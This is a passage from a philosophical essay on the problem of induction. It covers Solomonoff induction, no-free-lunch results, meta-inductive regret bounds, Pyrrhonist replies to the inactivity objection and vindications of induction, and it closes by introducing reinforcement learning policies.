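Sterkenburg holds that the escape fails because a forecast is a ratio of two such values. As the calculation continues, the estimates of *M*(*x*1) and *M*(*x*) both rise, so their ratio can go up or down. He proves by contradiction that the forecasts are not semi-computable. If they were, we could start with a run of ones and calculate until some forecast of another 1 passes one half, which must eventually happen because the predictor learns the sequence of all ones. At that point we put in a 0, start another run of ones, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives a probability of more than one half to a 1 wherever the sequence has one of these 0s, which contradicts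 its ability to learn every computable sequence.

Anyone using the predictor would have to stop calculating at some point and accept the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, it is hard to see how anyone could follow the procedure. Sterkenburg adds that giving predictors access to answers that no program can compute doesn't help, since a version of the argument works at every level of such access. Someone willing to give up computability altogether could use the plain mixture, which is simpler and already learns every computable pattern.

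### The case for Solomonoff induction

Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff did solve the problem of induction, much as classical logic solved the problem of how to reason deductively. They regard his predictor as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Similarly, nobody can search every possible game of chess, but programs that search a small part of the possibilities play extremely well. They also point out that if any computable predictor does well on an incomputable source, Solomonoff's predictor does too.

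Their bound on future errors is more directly relevant to Hume. Suppose a sequence repeats one image whose shortest description takes about a million bits. Before the learner has seen any of it, the bound on its total error is of the order of a million. After one complete copy, the bound on all remaining error is very small, because a program can copy what has already appeared with a short instruction. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the bound becomes small if the future resembles the past. If a different image replaces the first after a thousand copies, the bound can be almost as large as at the start. We can therefore use the theorem to work out how useful the past is in each possible world, but we can't use it to find out which of those worlds is ours.

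The comparison with chess is also weaker than it looks. A chess program that could search to the end of every game would find the best move, and we can test a limited program by playing against it. But Sterkenburg shows that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable universal machine (one that can run every program) and suitable limits on the calculation, so advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor excludes no computable predictor. Every approximation also loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, which was the reason for admiring the original.

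The choice of universal machine matters because Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to whatever has a shorter description on that machine. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice matters only for short sequences, and that we can lengthen any sequence by putting everything we already know in front of it. Sterkenburg disagrees, because for every pair of these predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. On a computable sequence both predictors are eventually right, so the dispute there is about how long that takes. If one machine gives the true pattern a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup> and another gives it 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, the guarantee allows the first predictor 100 bad forecasts and the second a million.

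Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports a preference for simplicity. The proof of convergence requires only that every hypothesis has a positive weight, so it also holds if the long programs come early in the list. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can describe briefly, and noted a similarity with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to treat this tendency as a particular inductive bias and ask which data it suits.

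### Better predictors but no best one

Belot (2020) shows in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* how to improve any predictor that gives yes-or-no answers. The construction uses a sequence that the predictor never masters, in Smith's sense of making no more errors after some point. A new predictor counts its own errors. While the count is even, it copies the old predictor, and while the count is odd, it predicts the next bit of the missed sequence. It masters the missed sequence, because it makes no more errors there once the count is odd. It also masters every sequence that the old predictor masters, because eventually it is either copying the old predictor after that predictor's last error or making no errors in the other mode. If the old predictor is computable, Putnam's construction supplies a computable sequence to add, so the new one is computable too. The new predictor still misses some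 other sequence, so we can improve it in the same way, and no predictor is the best.

Every yes-or-no predictor, like the three-bit machine, has a counterpart that succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences. Belot proves that this remains true if we allow a predictor to make infinitely many errors, as long as the fraction of its predictions that are wrong shrinks to zero.

Belot also compares how common success and failure are. A predictor masters only countably many sequences (few enough to put in a list) and fails on uncountably many. Under the more tolerant standard it succeeds on uncountably many too, but a game shows how easily someone could disrupt that success. Two players take turns adding a block of bits to a sequence. One wants the predictor's share of errors to shrink to zero, and the other, a spoiler, wants to prevent this. On each turn the spoiler can add at least as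 many bits as the sequence already has, each the opposite of what the predictor expects. At least half of all the predictions are then wrong after each of the spoiler's turns, so the spoiler can always win. The game doesn't give a probability that nature will disrupt success in this way.

A learner can make only finitely many errors even on some sets of hypotheses larger than Solomonoff's. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, studies a game in which nature fixes one hypothesis and the learner labels items one after another. Suppose the learner knows only that exactly one real number is labelled 1 and all others are labelled 0. There are uncountably many such hypotheses, but a learner that predicts 0 until its first error makes at most one error, since that error reveals the number.

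Lu proves that a learner can be guaranteed to make only finitely many errors if and only if we can divide the hypotheses into a list of classes, each with a learner that never exceeds some fixed number of errors. The combined learner adds each of these learners' errors so far to its place on the list, then copies the one with the lowest total. If the truth is in the third class, whose learner makes at most four errors, the combined learner makes at most (4 + 3)<sup>2</sup> = 49 errors. But it never finds out for certain which class contains the truth, so it can't tell whether its latest error was its last. The guarantee also depends on the truth being in one of the classes.

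### Competing with other methods

In slides from 2020, Schurz considers Solomonoff's weights alongside two other ways of assigning probabilities in advance and asks for a justification of induction that depends on none of them. His answer is *meta-induction*, which applies induction to the records of prediction methods instead of directly to events. In *Hume's Problem Solved*, Schurz (2019) accepts that no non-circular argument can show that induction is *reliable*, but argues that meta-induction is *optimal*, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best method available to the learner. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, describes this as a refinement of Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction will succeed if any method can.

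The mathematics is easiest with logarithmic loss, where a forecaster that gave probability *p* to what happened has a loss of −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of one half and two bits for one quarter. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the total loss over a sequence *x* is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence.

Now let the learner mix a pool of methods with positive weights, as Solomonoff mixes hypotheses. The mixture *M*(*x*) is a sum that includes the term *w*(*i*)*P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), so it is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

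−log<sub>2</sub> *M*(*x*) ≤ −log<sub>2</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) − log<sub>2</sub> *w*(*i*).

The left side is the learner's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of method *i*. The learner's regret relative to method *i* is therefore at most −log<sub>2</sub> *w*(*i*). With eight equally weighted methods, the bound is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits in total, however long the sequence is and whatever produces it.

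For example, suppose each of eight methods assigns probability 1 to the sequence repeating a different three-bit block, from 000 to 111. If the sequence is 011011…, four methods predict 0 for the first bit and four predict 1, so the mixture forecasts one half and loses one bit. It loses another bit on each of the next two forecasts, because each observed bit rules out half of the remaining methods. After that, only the method for 011 is left, and the mixture loses nothing more. That method is the best of the eight and loses nothing, so the regret is exactly 3 bits.

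### Losses between zero and one

A weaker guarantee holds for other measures of loss, provided that each forecast's loss is between 0 and 1 and the measure is convex. Convex means that the loss from the average of several forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. The distance between forecast and outcome is one such measure.

The learner gives each of *N* methods a weight proportional to e<sup>−η*L*</sup>, where *L* is the method's total loss so far and η is a small positive number, and predicts the weighted average. Before normalisation, the sum of these weights starts at *N*. In each round its logarithm falls by at least η times the learner's loss, minus a correction of at most η<sup>2</sup>/8 (by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma). After *T* rounds the sum is still at least as large as the best method's own term, so its logarithm is at least −η times that method's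 total loss. Combining these facts gives

regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), where it equals √(*T* ln *N*/2). The average regret per round is therefore at most

√(ln *N*/(2*T*)).

For 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.011. With a million methods, it rises only to about 0.026, and four times as many rounds would halve it.

A learner that must predict either 0 or 1 cannot always get this guarantee without randomizing. It can't average the predictions of different rules, because the average may fall between 0 and 1. If the learner is deterministic, an opponent who knows its rule can make it wrong in every round, as with the eight-state machine. A rule that always predicts 0 and a rule that always predicts 1 are never wrong in the same round, so one of them is wrong in at most half the rounds. The learner's regret relative to that rule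 is therefore at least one half per round, however long the sequence.

If the learner instead predicts 1 with a probability equal to the weighted average, its expected number of errors is the sum of the distances between these probabilities and the outcomes, so the bound for convex loss applies to it. The opponent may know the probabilities but must fix each bit before the learner randomly draws its prediction.

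The guarantee can also cover cases where the best method changes over time. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) treats each schedule for switching between methods as a single method. With 10 methods, 10,000 rounds and exactly three switches, there are about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> schedules. For that many schedules, the formula gives an average regret of at most about 0.042 relative to the best schedule.

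### What a bounded learner gains

This result is unusual because it assumes nothing about the world. It holds even if the cook changes supplier, emeralds turn out to be blue, or an opponent chooses every outcome. The record-keeping also takes little memory. If ten methods each give yes-or-no predictions for 10,000 rounds, their error counts fit in 140 bits, though the learner still has to run all ten methods or watch someone else run them.

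However, the guarantee only compares the mixture with the methods in its pool, and these may all be bad. In Putnam's construction, an opponent always chooses a bit to which the learner gives probability at most one half. Against this opponent, our mixture of eight methods loses at least 10,000 bits in 10,000 rounds. Its regret to each method is at most 3 bits, so every method in the pool must have lost at least 9,997. A forecaster who always says one half would have lost 10,000. The bound doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems for the same reason. Averaged over all sequences, the learner still does no better than guessing, because on most sequences no method in its pool does much better than that.

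Schurz's distinction between optimality and reliability is a fair answer to this objection, since he does not promise that any method will succeed. The learner can also limit its loss by adding the cautious forecaster to its pool. With distance as the loss, that forecaster loses one half per round in every world, so with 10 methods and 10,000 rounds the learner loses an average of at most about 0.511 per round.

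Schurz's claim covers the methods accessible to the learner, since an inaccessible method is no use to anyone who wants advice. A harder objection is that people keep inventing new methods. Sterkenburg argues that Schurz therefore needs a notion of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool of methods.

Logarithmic loss allows a partial solution. We can reserve a weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) for the *i*th method to arrive, because these weights add up to one. Until a method arrives, we treat its forecasts as identical to the learner's, which adds nothing to the regret. After the thousandth method arrives, the learner's regret to it is at most log<sub>2</sub> 1,001,000, or just under 20 bits. This handles a growing pool of methods, but it cannot recover what the learner lost before a method arrived, and it doesn't help with good methods that nobody ever thinks of. The learner's limits therefore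 determine its pool much as they determine its groupings.

### From past success to the next prediction

Schurz also wants to justify ordinary induction about bread and emeralds. He argues that methods based on ordinary induction have so far been more successful than their rivals, so someone who follows meta-induction should use them now. He claims that this avoids Hume's circle because the mathematical argument for meta-induction doesn't rely on past success. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) extends the account from predictions to general claims.

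Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, finds no convincing argument for this transfer from meta-induction to ordinary induction. The emerald example gives a good reason to share her doubt. If the pool consists of a method that always predicts green and one that follows the grue hypothesis, and both start with equal weights, their weights stay equal until 2040 because their records are identical. The meta-inductive learner therefore assigns probability one half to green for the first emerald of 2040. Whichever colour turns up, it loses one bit, exactly as the bound allows, and then follows the right method. So the guarantee holds, but the learner has no reason to expect green. It could start with a higher weight for the green method, but Schurz hoped to do without that kind of preference.

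Even when the records differ, the theorem applies to a whole course of predictions, not to the next one. An average regret of 0.011 over 10,000 rounds allows a total of about 107, so the bound alone does not rule out a hundred consecutive failures starting tomorrow, all on rounds where the best method is right. The theorem supports a policy of adjusting weights over many rounds, but it does not show that today's most successful method will probably be right tomorrow. I find the policy well supported, but it does not answer Hume's question about the next case, such as whether tomorrow's loaf of bread will nourish us.

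### Agents that have to test their hypotheses

These regret bounds assume that the learner can calculate what every method would have lost. But an agent often sees only the reward for the action it took. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for this case that an agent with limited computing power can meet.

The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates a reward between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must also keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended options. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in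 those tests fall further and further short of the promised ones.

Suppose that at step *t* the agent can take either a known sum between 0 and 1 or the 2<sup>*t*</sup>th binary digit of π, which it cannot calculate in time. Following the hypothesis "take the sum and expect exactly that sum" always earns the predicted amount, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sum. If the digits look random to the agent, following the hypothesis "take the digit and expect slightly less than one half" also earns at least the predicted amount on average, so the agent's estimates must approach at least the larger of the sum and one half. Because the agent must not overestimate, it also has to earn that much, which it can do only by nearly always taking the digit when the sum is below one half and the sum when it is above.

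Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an environment that reverses the agent's choice, much as Putnam's sequence reverses a predictor's forecast. One option pays one half for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes it always gets 0. An agent that knew the value of each option in advance would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the new standard doesn't need this knowledge. It tests hypotheses that predict more than one half from the risky option, finds that the option pays nothing when taken, and learns to take the certain half nearly every time.

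The standard is relative to a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all computer programs of eight megabytes. It does not require an agent that covers this whole set to test a nine-megabyte program, even a better one. It also constrains the agent only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept today when betting on an unproved mathematical conjecture.

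## A sceptic who withholds belief but must act

A guarantee about the long run does not settle what an agent should do today. Someone who sees no reason to expect bread to nourish her must still eat something or go hungry, and either choice has consequences. Since antiquity, critics of scepticism have argued that nobody can act without beliefs about what will happen, and that a sceptic who stays alive has therefore abandoned scepticism.

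### The inactivity objection

The Pyrrhonists, Greek sceptics named after Pyrrho, looked for an equally convincing counterargument to every argument and then suspended judgement. The fullest account of their position comes from Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE. In a passage quoted in Norton's draft chapter *The Problem of Induction* (2021), Sextus applies this method to induction. If we infer a universal claim from some of its instances, an instance we left out may contradict it. If we try to examine them all, we will never finish, because there are infinitely many. Sextus was already using a premise about finiteness to object to induction.

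*Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs* (Grgić, 2016) discusses two charges that opponents made against the Pyrrhonists. The first was that a person who suspends judgement about everything will never choose or avoid anything, "staying fixed like some vegetable". The second was that a sceptic who does choose is inconsistent. For example, if a tyrant orders her to do something unspeakable or die, she seems to believe that whichever option she rejects is worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism*, even leaving a room without walking into a wall may involve beliefs.

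Sextus answered that sceptics follow appearances without judging whether things are as they appear. They perceive and think as nature enables them to, eat when they are hungry, keep the laws and customs of their community, and practise the crafts they have learned. Under the tyrant, such a sceptic would act as her upbringing inclines her to, without believing that the alternative is bad by nature.

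This ordinary life includes induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) quotes Sextus's remark that he and his fellow sceptics assume fire from smoke and an earlier wound from a scar. Plínio Junqueira Smith (2007) finds Hume's account of causal inference closely related to this part of Pyrrhonism. A Pyrrhonist who leaves a building when she smells smoke treats today's smoke like earlier smoke, which is correct only if there is some danger of fire. She therefore has an inductive hypothesis, whatever she says about her beliefs.

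Grgić points out a difficulty in the Pyrrhonist reply. The sceptic can't help it if a room feels hot to her, but she still has to decide whether to move. Appearances can also conflict, so she needs some way to choose between them. He answers that appearances guide her only in the minimal sense that she cannot reject them, while she has suspended judgement about everything else. The difficulty doesn't arise for an eight-state machine, because its current state and next input determine what it does.

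### Belief, acceptance or neither

Scholars disagree about whether the Pyrrhonist who runs from smoke believes there is a fire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Michael Frede thought she does, because he read Sextus as giving up only beliefs that rest on weighing arguments and keeping those that come from being struck by how things are. Myles Burnyeat and Jonathan Barnes thought she has no beliefs at all and only acknowledges how things appear to her. Barnes compared this to saying "ouch", which expresses a pain without stating that one has it. Gisela Striker replied that acting in a certain way is enough to have a belief in a weak sense of the word, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

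In Striker's weak sense, a one-state machine that always predicts green believes that the next emerald will be green. But people can follow the same policy with very different opinions. Suppose a forager never eats unfamiliar mushrooms. If she gains one unit of value from eating a safe one and loses 999 from eating a poisonous one, avoiding them is the better policy whenever the probability of poison is above one in a thousand. She might therefore follow this policy whether she thinks nearly all of them are poisonous or nearly all are safe.

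If she is also willing to bet at even odds that the next mushroom is safe, she does not believe that it is poisonous. She only *accepts* that it is, meaning that she treats it as true for some purpose, in this case deciding what to eat but not how to bet. Her eating policy requires only a weak inductive hypothesis, that more than one unfamiliar mushroom in a thousand is poisonous.

The distinction between belief and acceptance depends on having several kinds of decision to make. The emerald predictor has only one, so its behaviour cannot show whether it believes that emeralds are green or accepts this for the purpose of predicting. It seems best to say that it does neither, unless we use "belief" in Striker's weak sense. When a learner has more kinds of response, each decision with different stakes narrows the range of probabilities that would explain its behaviour.

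### Hume as agent and philosopher

Hume considers a version of the inactivity objection in the fourth section of the *Enquiry*. An opponent tells him that his daily reliance on past experience refutes his doubts. Hume replies that the opponent has misunderstood the question. As an agent he is quite satisfied, but as a philosopher with some curiosity he wants to know what the inference from past experience rests on.

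At the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume himself uses the objection against the Pyrrhonists, saying that if everyone always followed their principles, people would sink into lethargy and die. Millican (2012), in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, notes that a consistent Pyrrhonist could deny this, since without induction we have no reason to expect people who stop eating to die. Hume can't prove otherwise to such an opponent, but he thinks he doesn't need to. In the *Treatise* he wrote that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe and feel. If he is right about human psychology, the sceptic will go back to making inferences as soon as she leaves her study.

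Millican argues that Hume's position is consistent. Hume shows that induction has no independent rational warrant, and endorses it anyway. He rejects the assumption that we should rely only on methods that have such a warrant. He gives our faculties some initial trust and would withdraw it only if investigation found a fault in them. The lack of a foundation is a reason to be modest about questions such as the origin of worlds, but not to stop expecting fire to burn.

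Hume describes a more specific necessity than the one that follows from limited memory. Limited memory forces a learner to group histories in some way, whereas custom makes people expect heat from flames in particular. But even this specific compulsion only explains why people expect heat, and is no evidence that the next flame will be hot.

### Nobody can be required to do the impossible

The sceptic's critic can turn unavoidability into an argument with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

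1. Nobody can be required to do what is impossible for them.
2. A finite learner that must act cannot avoid treating some unobserved cases alike, so it cannot avoid having some inductive hypothesis.
3. Nobody can therefore require such a learner to have no inductive hypothesis.
4. Nobody can therefore fault it simply for having one.

The argument applies only to a learner that must act, because one that is free to leave a question unanswered can avoid having a hypothesis about it. The first premise is more plausible for actions than for beliefs, since we may call a deluded person's belief unreasonable even though she cannot give it up. The argument uses this premise only for policies, which are more like actions than beliefs.

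With these limits the argument succeeds, and it is a good reply to anyone who demands that a finite agent assume nothing, but it can't show that the agent should have one hypothesis rather than another. Suppose we keep the three-bit machine's transition table and change only the prediction in each of its eight states. There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to assign the predictions, including those of the three-bit machine and its twin. Every such machine must have one of these assignments, but an engineer could turn the three-bit machine into its twin, or the twin into the three-bit machine, by reversing the output. She therefore can't justify choosing one of the two assignments by saying that she had to choose something.

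Even for a creature that can't change its hypothesis, the argument provides an excuse, not a justification. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is not to blame for the crash, but that doesn't make the car safe. A creature built by evolution or an engineer to expect the opposite of every pattern would have the same excuse we do.

### Standards and starting points

In 1952 the British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that asking for a justification of induction as a whole makes no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared it with asking whether a country's legal system is legal. We can ask whether a particular act is legal, because the law supplies the standard, but there is no further law by which to judge the law itself. Similarly, we can ask whether somebody has good evidence that all ravens are black. Having seen many black ravens in varied conditions,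 and none of another colour, is what we *mean* by good evidence. On his view, it is therefore true by definition that relying on induction is reasonable.

Strawson allowed that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate, factual question. Laurence BonJour objected that this is the question Hume raised, since Hume wanted a reason to think inductive conclusions are likely to be true. Strawson excludes the counterinductive learner only by calling it unreasonable. A community of counterinductive learners could have its own word for conforming to its standards, and that word would not apply to our inferences. Strawson's argument also doesn't depend on the learner being finite, since "reasonable" would mean the same for a learner with unlimited memory.

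Crispin Wright (2004) accepts that we hold a substantive assumption, but argues that we may hold it without having justified it. He distinguishes justification from *entitlement*, a rational right to hold a proposition without basing it on an argument, and counts the uniformity of nature among the propositions we are entitled to hold. The idea of entitlement grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about the "hinges" on which enquiry turns. If we had to support every assumption before using it, we could never begin any enquiry.

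This resembles the argument from unavoidability, but the obstacle is an endless chain of reasons rather than a shortage of memory, so unlimited storage would not remove it. Wesley Salmon objected that proposals of this kind make scientific method a matter of faith. Wright's list of entitlements excludes the counterinductive learner if it includes uniformity but not the opposite assumption. But either assumption could serve as a hinge for enquiry, so the need for a hinge can't explain why we are entitled to ours and the counterinductive learner is not entitled to its own. Goodman's emeralds raise a further difficulty, because a world in which all emeralds are grue is also uniform in one respect.

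### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach accepted that Hume's argument was unanswerable but thought we could have a good reason to use induction anyway. He compared us to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could. Philosophers call this kind of argument a vindication.

For Reichenbach, the aim of induction is to find the long-run frequency of some kind of event, such as the share of loaves that nourish. If *m* out of *n* loaves have nourished so far, his rule is to *posit* a long-run frequency of *m*/*n*. A posit is a statement we treat as true in the way we place a bet, so we accept it rather than believe it. The possible outcomes are as follows.

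| | The frequency approaches a limit | The frequency has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive rule | Eventually stays as close to the limit as we like | Fails |
| Any other rule | May succeed or fail | Fails |

The entry at the top left follows from the definition of a limit. If *m*/*n* approaches *p*, then for any margin we choose, *m*/*n* stays within that margin of *p* from some point on. The inductive rule posits *m*/*n*, so its posits also stay within that margin, and the rule therefore succeeds if any rule can.

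Reichenbach recognised that many other rules share this guarantee. One is to posit 1 − *m*/*n* for the first million observations and *m*/*n* after that. If 90 per cent of loaves nourish, someone following this rule will posit about 10 per cent for her whole life, even though her rule would eventually find the limit. The vindication excludes only a learner who always posits 1 − *m*/*n*, because those posits approach 1 − *p*, which is correct only if *p* is one half. Reichenbach preferred the plain rule, which he considered easier to handle and less risky, but ease of handling is no reason to expect it to be closer to the truth over the next thousand loaves.

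A finite learner faces a further difficulty because the inductive rule needs counters that grow with the number of observations. A machine with eight states and one posit for each can make at most eight different posits, so some possible frequency is at least 1/16 away from all of them. No finite machine of this kind can be guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to every limiting frequency.

Reichenbach said that someone who wants to fish in unknown waters should cast a net, since otherwise she will certainly catch nothing. Marc Lange objected that this assumes trying has no downside. The inactivity objection gives Reichenbach a partial answer, because declining to predict also has a downside for an agent that has to eat. But which downside is greater depends on the case, so Reichenbach's vindication doesn't support using induction in all circumstances. Schurz's meta-induction is a later attempt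 to improve on it, with guarantees that also cover shorter runs.

### Ravens that nobody will ever see

Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, develops Reichenbach's approach so that it also constrains the short run. His example is the question of whether all ravens are black, including those nobody will ever observe. An inquirer observes objects one at a time, and each is a black raven, a raven of another colour or something that isn't a raven. After each observation, the inquirer follows a method to answer "yes" or "no", or to suspend judgement. Lin assumes only that ravens do not change colour.

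No method can find the truth in every possible world. If a demon always hides a white raven behind the inquirer, she will see exactly what she would see if all ravens were black. Any method that settles on the right answer in one of these worlds fails in the other. So most theories of learning either assume that a non-black raven would eventually turn up or ask only about the ravens that the inquirer will observe. Lin instead looks for the highest standard that any method can meet, and argues that the best methods must meet it.

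Lin's standard has three parts. A method must be *stable*, meaning that once it gives the true answer, it keeps giving that answer. It must settle on the truth *almost everywhere*, whichever answer is true. And no other method may succeed in all the same worlds and more. To define "almost everywhere", Lin counts two worlds as closer together the longer their observations agree. The set of worlds where a method fails is negligible if every neighbourhood contains a smaller one with no failures in it.

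The inquirer can meet this standard by answering "yes" until she sees a non-black raven and "no" from then on. This method fails only in worlds where a non-black raven exists but she never sees one. Those failures are negligible among the worlds where the correct answer is "no", because however many black ravens she has seen, the next could be white, and the method succeeds in every world where the next one is white.

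Suppose a counterinductive method answers "no" after seeing only black ravens. This answer is true in some worlds where a white raven turns up later. Stability requires the method to keep answering "no" in all those worlds, however long the white raven takes to appear, so it must never change to "yes" while the ravens stay black. But then it fails in every world that begins with those observations and contains only black ravens. These worlds form a whole neighbourhood, so the method can't meet the standard. The same reasoning excludes a learner that is counterinductive only for the first million observations, which Reichenbach could not exclude. A sceptic who never answers while the ravens are black fails in every world where all ravens are black. But the standard allows someone to suspend judgement for the first hundred objects, whether or not they are ravens, and then answer as the inductive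 method does. She ends up right in exactly the same worlds as that method, so the standard doesn't determine how many observations are enough.

The argument doesn't rely on finite memory, since Lin's methods give an answer for every finite sequence of observations and have no storage limit. The inductive method needs only one bit of memory, to record whether a non-black raven has appeared, but a method that always answers "no" needs no memory at all.

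Lin's argument depends on accepting his ranking of standards and on setting aside the worlds that "almost everywhere" excludes. Those worlds form a negligible set, but a negligible set need not be improbable, so the theorem doesn't show that the demon's worlds are unlikely. Lin says he isn't trying to answer every conceivable sceptic. Goodman's riddle is a more serious difficulty. A raven is "blite" if it is first examined before 2040 and is black, or if it is not examined before 2040 and is white. The question whether all ravens are blite has the same structure as the question whether all ravens are black, so after enough black ravens before 2040, the same reasoning leads to "yes" for both. The two answers conflict over any raven that nobody examines by then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar dispute about how well formal learning theory, the field Lin is extending,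 deals with the riddle. Lin's argument therefore excludes the counterinductive learner only after we have chosen which question to ask.

### Minds that evolved and examine themselves

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine found some encouragement about induction in Darwin. He argued that if our innate sense of similarity is hereditary, natural selection will have favoured the versions that led to successful predictions. Animals that kept expecting nourishment from poisonous berries would have left fewer descendants. This would partly explain why our inductions do better than guesses. Scientists reached the theory of natural selection by induction, but Quine did not think this was a serious objection to using it to support induction, because he saw philosophy as continuous with science and not as its foundation.

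Selection can eliminate counterinductive creatures whose predictions have failed, but it can't distinguish between creatures that differ only in what they will do later. Before 2040, animals that expect all emeralds to be grue would eat, flee and breed exactly like animals that expect them to be green. Selection also rewards useful policies more directly than true beliefs, as the forager's mushrooms show. It acts on creatures that have to find food before they starve, but it would act the same way on creatures with unlimited memory.

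The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky combines the appeal to evolution with a defence of one kind of circular reasoning. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), he asks why he should trust his own brain or Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. He answers by examining how well they have worked and how they came about, using the same brain and principles because he has nothing else to use. He distinguishes this from declaring an assumption beyond question, because the examination could turn out badly. If the future stopped resembling the past, he would begin to doubt the principle that it will.

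He admits that there could be minds that expect a thing to stop happening if it has happened often. When asked why they keep using an assumption that always fails, they would reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Salmon had made the same point in 1963. Most counterinductive arguments have failed, so by the counterinductive rule they will not go on failing. If a method is justified whenever its own rule supports it, then counterinduction is justified too.

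A learner that judges its own method inductively will trust the method while it works and doubt it when it fails. A counterinductive learner will do the reverse, so if its method worked, it would conclude that it should stop using it. This is odd, but the sceptic can ask why a good record is a reason for trust, and the answer uses induction again. David Papineau, who defended arguments of this kind, said they are "not supposed to do very much". They can show whether our beliefs are consistent with each other, but can't persuade someone who doesn't already reason inductively.

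Yudkowsky's claim that there is "nothing else to use" is also about what is unavoidable, but it doesn't depend on limited memory, because even a mind that remembered everything would have to use itself to examine itself. He uses natural selection to explain why our minds are not counterinductive, an explanation with the same limits as Quine's.

One of his examples shows that we shouldn't want to exclude every counterinductive learner anyway. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the proportion of red stays fixed from draw to draw, and every proportion was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. But if the urn started with ten red and ten white balls and nobody puts any back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. In the second case, each white ball drawn makes another white one less likely, so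 someone who expects a change of colour is reasoning well.

### Local facts

Norton's theory fits the urn example easily. He denies that there are any universal rules of induction and holds that particular facts about the case warrant each inference. The fact that nobody returns the balls warrants expecting red. In Goodman's example, one piece of copper is a good guide to the rest because samples of an element usually share such properties, but no comparable fact connects the men in a room. Norton argues that if these inferences rely on no general rule, Hume's charge of circularity does not apply to them.

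The obvious objection is that these facts need support too, which leads to the regress that Sober acknowledged. Norton replies that scientists in a mature science normally adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it to warrant an inference, and later find independent support for it. The lines of support cross and sometimes form loops, but he thinks this is harmless because ordinary research would correct any loop that produced a contradiction or left a result undetermined. Critics doubt that he can do without general rules altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also disagree about whether replacing Hume's circle with a regress removes the sceptical conclusion.

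On this account, a counterinductive learner is wrong about emeralds if the facts about minerals are as we think, and may be right about urns. This is more sensible than a general ban on counterinduction. But a sceptic can describe a body of science that agrees with ours on every observation so far, includes a change in 2040, and has parts that support each other as ours do. Norton could answer that only true facts warrant inferences, so at most one of the two sciences has the warrant, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know which one.

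Norton's theory makes no use of finiteness, and it is awkward to apply to small learners. He holds that the justification of induction is spread across the whole of mature science, which no single person could survey. He does not consider this a problem because he treats support as a relation between propositions that holds whatever anyone believes. An eight-state machine stores no facts about emeralds or urns, so the facts that warrant its predictions, if there are any, must lie outside it. An engineer who knows those facts can choose a suitable transition table, but the machine would run just as well with an unsuitable one.

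## A game-playing agent trained to reach a coin

An engineer who fills in a transition table herself can use what she knows about emeralds or urns. In reinforcement learning, she instead supplies a score for good results, and a training procedure adjusts the machine until it scores well. Very different rules of behaviour can earn the same score in training, and they may produce different actions as soon as the machine meets a new situation.

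### Rewards and policies

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes a bird that can step on any of three levers. Each lever releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird doesn't know. On each turn, the bird takes an action (stepping on a lever) and receives an observation (seeds or nothing). The reward is a number that measures how good the result was, such as 1 for seeds and 0 for nothing.

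A policy is the rule the learner, or agent, uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function that gives each action a probability after every possible history, where a history now includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. An agent, on this definition, is a policy. The reinforcement learning problem is to find, among the available agents, one that performs best in a given environment. Performance might mean the average reward per step, or a total in which later rewards count for less.

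The bird's actions affect what it observes, which was not true of our bit predictors. If it only steps on the third lever, it will never find out that the first one releases more seeds. It therefore has to give up some seeds now and then to explore.

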